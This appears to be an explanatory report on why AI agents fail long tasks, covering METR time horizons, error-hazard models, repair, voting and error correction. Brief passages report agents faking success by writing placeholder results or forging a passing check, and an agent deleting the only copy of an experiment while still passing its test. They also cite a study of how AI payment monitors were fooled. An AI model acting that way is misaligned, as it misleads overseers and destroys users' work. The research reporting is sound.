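Some failures did depend on how far the agent had got. In 15% of the failed runs that the researchers examined from the one-at-a-time version, the agent did almost nothing on later tasks before declaring them finished. More often, the agent produced the right kind of file with a wrong value or format.

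Errors may also cluster in some runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) measured this on ALFWorld and found that multiplying average step accuracies underestimates how often an agent gets through more than a few steps without error. Khanal and colleagues instead expect linked errors to make long tasks fail more often. Both can be right, because the first prediction uses average accuracy over a whole run and the second uses accuracy at the start of the run.

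*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an extreme case from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to the model's memory filling up. Chen and colleagues conclude that assuming independent errors gives a useful baseline for comparison, not an established law.

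Past errors can even help an agent recover from later ones. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered without help from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type.

### A rising error rate and the speed of improvement

If errors grow faster than the length of the task, long tasks could become feasible more abruptly. Suppose the success rate on a task of n steps is exp(−εnᵏ), where ε sets the overall level of error. When k = 1, the hazard rate is constant and this is the formula used earlier. When k = 2, the hazard rate rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken. Setting the success rate to 50% gives the horizon:

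H = (0.69/ε)^(1/k).

Halving ε doubles the horizon when the hazard is constant (k = 1), but lengthens it by only 41% when the hazard rises during a run with k = 2. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR measured, then with k = 2 ε must fall fourfold in that time. Raising success on a task of fixed length from 10% to 90% requires ε to fall by a factor of 21.9, whatever the value of k. At METR's doubling rate, this takes about 31 months when k = 1, 16 months when k = 2, and 62 months when the hazard falls during a run with k = 0.5.

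This calculation assumes that better models reduce errors by the same proportion at every point in a run, and the value of k for real work is unsettled. Zhao finds that METR's data on repeated attempts could be explained either by a hazard that rises during a task or by tasks whose difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time people need to do them. Either explanation gives a k above 1, so success on a given task would improve faster than the constant-hazard formula predicts from the same growth in the horizon.

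## How success falls as tasks get longer

Much of the evidence on how agents' success falls with task length comes from METR's tests. Across METR's whole collection of tasks, agents succeed on long tasks more often than a constant hazard rate would predict, as if they became less likely to fail the longer they worked. This is compatible with the experiments in which errors build up during a run, because METR compares different tasks and does not track the errors within each one.

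### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people on its test tasks. The suite it released in January 2026 has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, who work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a one-hour and a four-hour attempt average two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

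An AI agent then gets the same instructions and tries each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to each AI's results. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) sets out the formula, which for a task that takes a person time t amounts to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is

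h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR originally put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, so β was about 1.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. In a January note on limitations, METR (2026) warns that improving on hard tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon. For the March note, METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which raised the success rate it predicted for long tasks.

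A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts only work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task. The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

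### The horizons in 2026

The table gives some of METR's early 2026 estimates of the 50% horizon, with 95% confidence intervals. The Opus 4.6 figures are as quoted in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
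| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour. The 50% horizon doubles every 197 days if the trend line starts with models from 2019, every 131 days (interval 107 to 161) if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024.

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR has few very long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours and says Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a model can solve nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can't measure how much longer a task the model could handle. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned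 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues addresses the shortage. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

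Cotra guessed in March that agents' time horizon on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if horizons that long could still be measured. Companies' own work seems much harder for agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) puts the 80% horizons projected from METR's trend at 33 times those OpenAI found internally.

### The half-life model

Ord began the 2025 analysis with a puzzle about what a time horizon means. An agent that can do an eight-hour task ought to manage a sixteen-hour one, it seems, by doing eight hours' work twice. If the hazard rate is constant, it often can't. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate, and the 50% horizon behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom:

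success rate = 0.5^(t/h).

As with the horizon counted in steps, requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon by a fixed factor. Compared with the 50% horizon,

- the 80% horizon is about 1/3 as long
- the 90% horizon is about 1/7 as long
- the 99% horizon is about 1/70 as long
- the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700 as long

and each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten again. An agent with a one-hour half-life can therefore do 52-second tasks 99% of the time. With a doubling time of seven months, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At 131 days per doubling, the wait is a little over two years.

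This model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, and Ord preferred it because it was simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. The fit is some evidence that agents fail long tasks because their errors compound and they are poor at recovering from them.

People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time at twelve hours, which is eight half-lives, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

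### A hazard that falls

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This is the next simplest model in survival analysis, the study of how the chance of failure changes over time. It adds one number, k, to the half-life formula:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

As in the earlier formula with k, a value below 1 means the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AIs clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was 0.37. The table shows what those values imply for tasks much shorter and much longer than the 50% horizon.

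| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AIs (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The 22% in the corner matches the human testers' results at twelve hours. A lower k raises success on long tasks and lowers it on short ones, so it isn't better or worse in itself.

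Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. The value of k had also barely changed as models improved over the years. Newer models had a lower hazard by the same proportion at every point in a task, which lengthened their horizons without changing the curve's shape.

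Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to be an exception because it had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, the pattern a human-like k would produce. But its k was similar to the other models'. Ord found this puzzling and tentatively attributed it to noise in the data for any single model.

### The uncertain 99% horizon

A clerk who hands over payments unchecked needs a success rate of 99%, so the 50% horizon is of little use to that clerk. METR publishes no 99% horizon, and estimates of it depend heavily on which curve one assumes. Here are the horizons of an AI that completes one-hour tasks half the time:

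| Success rate required | METR's curve (β = 1) | Constant hazard | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 hours | 3.3 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 6.7 minutes | 9.1 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 99.9% | 3.6 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve give fairly similar task lengths at a 10% success rate, and lengths within a factor of two of each other at 80%. At 99%, the lengths differ by a factor of about twelve. Ord reports a factor of twenty when the curves are fitted to METR's data.

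The gap arises because the chance of failure falls at different rates on the two curves as tasks get shorter. When t is much smaller than h, that chance is close to (t/h)^β on METR's curve and 0.69 × (t/h)^k on the Weibull curve. With the values in the table, each tenfold cut in task length reduces failures tenfold on METR's curve but only fourfold on the Weibull curve, and the difference compounds.

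The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better overall. In its March note, METR compared several curves by leaving out a group of similar tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing group. The Weibull curve predicted them about as well as METR's usual curve.

A direct test would need many very short tasks. On a three-second task, the two curves in the table predict failure rates of about 0.1% and 1%. If METR had a hundred such tasks and set up one wrongly, so that every attempt failed, that mistake alone would produce a 1% failure rate. METR likewise says it doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks and broken ones would distort the result.

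Extrapolating METR's curve to 99% also gives implausible results. It implies a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only about 15 seconds for Opus 4.6, because the curve for Opus 4.6 is shallower, even though its 50% horizon is twelve times as long. The slope for Opus 4.6 is probably wrong, since it is hard to believe that the newer model is less reliable on short tasks. In METR's comparison, a curve with the same slope for every AI best predicted the missing results.

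METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others, which is reasonable if the shape of the curve stays fixed. But a twentyfold difference in the starting point is 4.3 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the clerk could be right about the trend but wrong by 19 months about when a payment of a given length becomes safe to hand over. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before seeing any data, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

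Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizon estimates are off by about a factor of ten, based on a statistical model that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

If the hazard falls during a task, success on long tasks rises more slowly in calendar time. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.45/k doublings of the horizon, which is 7.4 when k is 0.6, compared with 4.45 for a constant hazard. At 131 days per doubling, the rise takes 32 months instead of 19. With METR's own curve and β = 1, it takes 6.3 doublings, or 27 months.

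These figures describe the average over many tasks, and a single task may behave differently. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard:

| Length of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 30% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 94% | 5% | 49.5% |

If the hazard were constant, the success rate at two hours would be 96% for the easy tasks and 9% for the hard ones. The actual rates are lower for both, so the hazard is rising within each kind. But the average success rate at two hours is 49.5%, which is higher than the 41% a constant hazard would give if applied to the one-hour average of 64%. Anyone who saw only the last column would therefore conclude that the hazard was falling.

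The same thing can happen in METR's data, where successes on long tasks may come mainly from the easier ones. Zhao objects to pooled results for this reason, and Ord had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote. So k could be 0.6 across tasks even if errors become more frequent within a run. We can't infer from this k that they do, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards would also produce a k below 1.

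There is good evidence that the mixture is large. METR found that, of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that, across 26 AIs, an AI's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if each attempt succeeded independently, with the probability that the curve gives for a task of that length.

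On one particular job, the change should therefore take less than the 32 months. In the extreme case, where every model either always solves a task or always fails it, an agent's success rate would go from 0% to 100% with a single new model.

Mixing also weakens the comparison between AIs and people. METR fits a separate curve to each AI, but its human curve combines people of different ability. Weaker people make up a smaller share of the successes on long tasks, just as harder tasks do, which would push the human k down. The gap between 0.37 and 0.6 therefore doesn't prove that people are better than agents at recovering from mistakes, though they may well be, as Ord suggests.

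### How well the numbers hold up

All these curves assume that the time a task takes a human is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

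The spline was nearly flat between two minutes and 30 minutes, and close to straight elsewhere. This means METR's half-hour tasks are not much harder for AIs than its two-minute ones. If an AI's ability improves steadily, its measured horizon will rise steadily to about two minutes, then jump to 30 without any jump in ability. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

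Their estimates predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight-line version did, on all twelve scores they used. The improvement came mostly from AIs of the GPT-4 era with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

They also calculated each AI's general ability on the tasks, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's smooth exponential may therefore track general ability more closely than the length of task an AI can do.

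The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates in its March note that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably somewhat too high, as the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR's rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

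In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction lowers them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

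The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale but doesn't change its slope. An error that grew with difficulty would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. For example, if METR's best engineers worked on its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than measured.

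The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of this. METR considers it the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR dropped the tasks whose text is public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because the dropped tasks included a handful of machine-learning problems that the model did especially well on.

The curve may not keep its shape beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could level off or steepen there. Cotra gives a reason to expect some levelling off, at least in software. One person has to hold the whole of a one-hour bug in mind, but teams routinely divide a six-month project into pieces. If agents could divide projects equally well, then one that could reliably do two weeks' work might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully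 work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly could itself take two months.

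## Checking and correcting errors before they spread

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that today's language models are bound to go wrong in long answers because their errors compound. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. LeCun assumes that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. This is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to a seminar slide in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce e but denies that it can remove the problem.

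This is the formula pⁿ with tokens as the steps, and it depends on the same assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls LeCun's 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption and Fridman asked whether the models might correct themselves.

The most important assumption in LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, is that nothing repairs an error. When a model writes a mathematical proof and a checking program such as Lean rejects a step, the model can go back and try another. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing whether a formula that allows for recovery fits real success rates better. If it does, LeCun's algebra is still right, but his formula doesn't correctly describe a model that works with a checker.

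It is less clear that a model can correct its own errors without help. Commenters on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* disagree about whether it is enough for a model to criticise its own reasoning. In the research that Chen and colleagues survey, self-correction without outside evidence does not reliably improve reasoning, which supports the doubters.

### One run with and without repair

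Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, offer a simple model of repair. At any moment a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond rescue. At each step:

- a clean run picks up an error with probability q
- a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r
- a contaminated run fails for good with probability b

Otherwise the run stays as it is. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with q = 3% and b = 5%. After one step, 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated. Without repair, 94.1% are clean after the second step. If r is 25%, a quarter of the contaminated runs come back, so 94.8% are clean. The gap is small at first, but it widens over a hundred steps:

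| State after 100 steps | No repair (r = 0) | Repair (r = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 58% |
| Contaminated | 6% | 6% |
| Failed for good | 89% | 36% |

The agent makes mistakes equally often in both columns, but repair keeps most of them from becoming fatal. At each step, a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail, so five in six errors end in recovery. This lowers the rate of fatal errors from 3% per step to about 0.5%.

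Repair slows LeCun's exponential decline by making e smaller, but doesn't stop it. After a thousand steps, only about 1% of the runs with repair have avoided permanent failure. The decline stops only if b is zero, meaning every error stays repairable however long it goes unnoticed. In that case, about 89% of runs would be clean at any given moment, no matter how long the task.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate one way the success rate can jump in a short time. An engineer can add a checker to an existing agent in a day. If that raised r from zero to 25%, the share of clean runs would rise from 5% to 58% with no improvement in the underlying model.

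### Majority voting

A fixed chance of repair isn't enough for a very long task, but engineers can add more checking as the task grows. The simplest method is to have the model do each step several times and take the majority answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, at least two of three are right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table also gives the result for five attempts, assuming only one possible wrong answer.

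| One attempt | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.97% | 99.999% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

For the assistant with 99% accuracy per step, taking the majority answer from three attempts at every step raises success on the hundred-step job from 37% to 97%, but triples the work. If a model is right only 40% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy, and more votes lower it further. But when there are many possible wrong answers and the errors scatter among them, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one to win.

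### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The table assumes that the vote counter makes no mistakes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked what happens when the counter can make mistakes too, as it can in a computer built entirely from unreliable parts.

Von Neumann's answer was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires and to restore it regularly with parts that take three wires and output the majority. Suppose each incoming wire is wrong with probability x, independently, and the part itself gives the opposite of the majority with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

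ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

These outputs feed another layer of parts, and so on. The share of wrong wires settles at 1.03% when ε is 1% and at 14.6% when ε is 10%, however many layers the signal passes through. But when ε is 20%, the share climbs with every layer towards 50%, at which point the wires carry no information about the original signal.

The limit for these parts is an error rate of one in six, or 16.7%. Just below it, at 16%, about 38% of the wires end up wrong, but in a bundle of a thousand the majority is still almost certain to be right. Above the limit, a bigger bundle does not help. Von Neumann's full construction needed much more reliable parts. The machine also can't be more reliable than the last part that produces its output.

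Quantum computers are the clearest modern case because their basic operations fail far more often than those of ordinary chips. In the late 1990s, several groups proved the threshold theorem, which shows that engineers can make a quantum computation of any length as reliable as they like by adding redundancy, provided the error rate of each operation is below a fixed limit and errors are not too strongly linked.

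A simplified example shows why the limit exists. Suppose a code spreads one unit of quantum information over several physical parts and can correct any single error, so it fails only when two errors occur together. If each place where an error can occur has an error with probability ε, and errors at any of 100 pairs of places would cause a failure, the encoded unit fails with probability of about 100ε². This is lower than ε only when ε is below 1%. Engineers can then encode the encoded units again, and each round squares the error rate and multiplies it by 100.

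| Rounds of encoding | Parts that fail 0.9% of the time | Parts that fail 1.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.81% | 1.21% |
| 3 | 0.43% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 21% |

The parts added for an error-correcting code make errors of their own, so the code removes more errors than they add only if the parts' error rate is below a certain limit. In 2024, Google's quantum computing group showed that its hardware was below that limit, since the error rate after correction roughly halved each time the group enlarged its code.

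This is a threshold in a stricter sense than anything in the formula pⁿ, because the same accuracy separates success from failure for tasks of every length. Without correction, any accuracy below 100% is too low for a long enough task, and the steep part of the curve moves closer to 100% as the task gets longer. In the example, parts that fail 0.9% of the time can get through a task of a million or a billion steps, given enough rounds of encoding, while parts that fail 1.1% of the time gain nothing from the code.

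### A million steps without an error

Language models can also pass such a limit on a suitable task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing.

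Their system makes a new call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Because the prompt leaves out the rest of the history, earlier mistakes can't influence the model in the way that Sinha and colleagues observed.

The system repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Against a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

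1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At 99.9% accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold. A lead of two would give a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and the system made no errors. *Ingest*, a set of online notes on the experiment, puts the cost at about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move.

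Voting on single moves is essential. Suppose a model with 99% accuracy on each move made a thousand moves in each call, and the system voted on the whole sequence. Most sequences would contain an error, so the system would need a great many before enough matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, solving the puzzle this way would cost about 17,000 times as much as voting on each move.

To show the threshold's effect in practice, the next table uses the same formula to give the number of votes needed for a 95% chance of completing the puzzle, again assuming a single wrong alternative.

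| Accuracy per move | Lead required | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | no lead is enough | – |
| 51% | 421 | about 21,000 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |

The puzzle abruptly becomes solvable in principle when a model's accuracy passes 50%, but the cost of solving it falls steadily as accuracy rises. A model at 51% could solve it at thousands of times the cost of a model at 99%. A buyer comparing the model's cost with the cost of doing the work by hand would therefore switch at some point well above 50%.

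The experiment is strong evidence that voting can limit compounding errors, but the task was unusually favourable. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps in advance. Under that strategy, every position had exactly one right move, and answers could be checked for an exact match. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the achievement as executing a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle, and that they chose it to test execution.

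They also made a first attempt at letting models divide up the work themselves, using multiplication problems. With enough votes, the system multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time. This is a step beyond following a supplied plan, though arithmetic breaks into small parts more neatly than most jobs.

Even in the puzzle, the errors were not fully independent. Independent errors would have made the first two votes both wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened much more often. The system reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which Meyerson and colleagues took as signs of confusion. Move 10,241 still needed 18 votes, and in the wrong answers they print for it, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

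### Finding the first mistake

Agents doing ordinary jobs seldom have each step checked by a vote, so their errors get fixed only if someone notices them. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first decision in each run that was wrong given the evidence available and led away from a solution.

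After a first mistake, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time. In 38.5% of these runs they never acknowledged the mistake, and when nothing was visibly broken they caught it about one time in seven. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct by itself. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery and noticing figures as directional because they come from smaller samples than the main results.

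Noticing a mistake was not enough to fix it. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, while computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing software test exposes an error even if the agent missed it, and a passing test confirms the repair. In the model of clean and contaminated runs, good tests raise r. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

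Errors also tended to follow other errors. Software agents made mistakes on 3.0% of the steps that came after a correct step and 40.4% of those that came after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference may come from pooling easy and hard tasks.

Wang and colleagues looked for missed chances to repair errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. Typically, an agent noticed that it was repeating itself and changed its next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the repetition. None of the attempted repairs fully removed an error. The study left out runs that a repair had saved, so this doesn't mean that r is zero. An AI model annotated the runs, and its choice of where the error began was within one step of the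 human label in 59% of the runs that had one.

Other AI models are not yet dependable checkers. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake, none found it in more than 27% of failed software runs or 32% of failed computer-use runs. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the human labels and used it to choose the best of several complete attempts at each task.

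| Test | One attempt | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Scout removed nearly half the failures on the first test and about a tenth on the second. Neither gain adds a full nine of reliability, and each task took several attempts, about five on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench. Choosing among attempts also works only if at least one succeeds and the user can discard the rest. A firm can generate five versions of a program and keep one, but it can't use this method to pay a supplier, because each attempt would send real money.

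### Errors that checking can't remove

Voting fails when the attempts share an error. Suppose a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the right one wins 23% of the time; if it must lead by ten, the right one wins 2% of the time. This problem can occur even when average accuracy is high. A model that always fails the same hundred steps in a million-step task has an average accuracy of 99.99%, but voting will never enable it to complete the task without errors.

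Checkers can also miss the same errors. If two checks each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both. If the second check misses 80% of the errors that the first one missed, 8% get past both. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors depended on a source of evidence that they shared. Counting independent sources instead of the monitors' votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best equally safe voting rule blocked 7.4%.

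Some steps also have no clear test of correctness. A system can count votes on a move in the Hanoi puzzle because two runs either agree or don't, but it can't do this for a business plan, since two good drafts may have hardly a sentence in common. Plausible mistakes are also harder to catch than obvious ones. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit errors from their tools but only 59% of wrong values that looked reasonable. Rahman and colleagues found that some agents faked success, such as by writing placeholder results or forging a passing check, most often on open-ended tasks without an automatic check.

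An error can also do its damage before anyone finds it, which corresponds to a high b. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still passed the test. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not bring back files it had deleted elsewhere.

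Retrying can itself cause damage. If a payment confirmation gets lost, an agent that assumes the payment failed and tries again will pay twice. In one test that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the original action in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. In another test, such keys cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% without making the agents any more accurate.

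## What each additional nine of reliability costs

Each further nine of reliability multiplies the length of task a system can finish by about ten. How soon long tasks become feasible therefore depends on what a nine costs. Engineers who run computer services or build aircraft have long had to pay for nines, and they often express them as downtime. *Five Nine Problems*, a blog post on software that must almost never fail, gives rough figures:

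| Share of time the service works | Downtime per year |
|---|---|
| 90% | 36.5 days |
| 99% | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | about 9 hours |
| 99.99% | 52 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5 minutes |
| 99.9999% | 30 seconds |

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a planned US air traffic control system that was to be down for no more than three seconds a year, which is about seven nines of availability.

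### Two cost laws

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought the Tesla team had gained two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, which is about 3.3 halvings, so the rate would have halved every six to nine months, close to the seven months used in earlier examples. Karpathy was speaking from memory, however, and was unsure of the number of nines.

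We can call this the constant-effort law. Under a tenfold-effort law, each nine takes about ten times as much effort as the one before, so the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to total effort. The table compares the two, counting the effort for the first nine as one unit.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | Total effort, constant cost | Total effort, tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|
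| 90% | 7 steps | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 steps | 2 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 3 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 4 | 1,000 |

If every additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of effort, the horizon becomes ten times longer each time that effort is spent. If each nine takes ten times as much effort as the one before, doubling the total effort only doubles the horizon.

Costs can rise even faster than that. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping its services running, says that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the last. The money goes to spare machines and to engineers who could have been building new features. But the cost varies widely, and Ewerlof notes in *10x/9 Rule* that a small tweak is sometimes enough to make a system more reliable.

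### Why rare faults are expensive to find

The tenfold-cost law has a mathematical basis in how programmers find bugs. Suppose a bug causes failures at random, λ times an hour on average, and programmers remove it after the first failure. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−λt). If it survives, it still causes λ failures an hour, so its expected failure rate after testing is λe^(−λt).

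Here is what that gives for three faults after 1,000 hours of testing:

| The fault causes a failure once every | Chance it survives | Expected failures per million hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|
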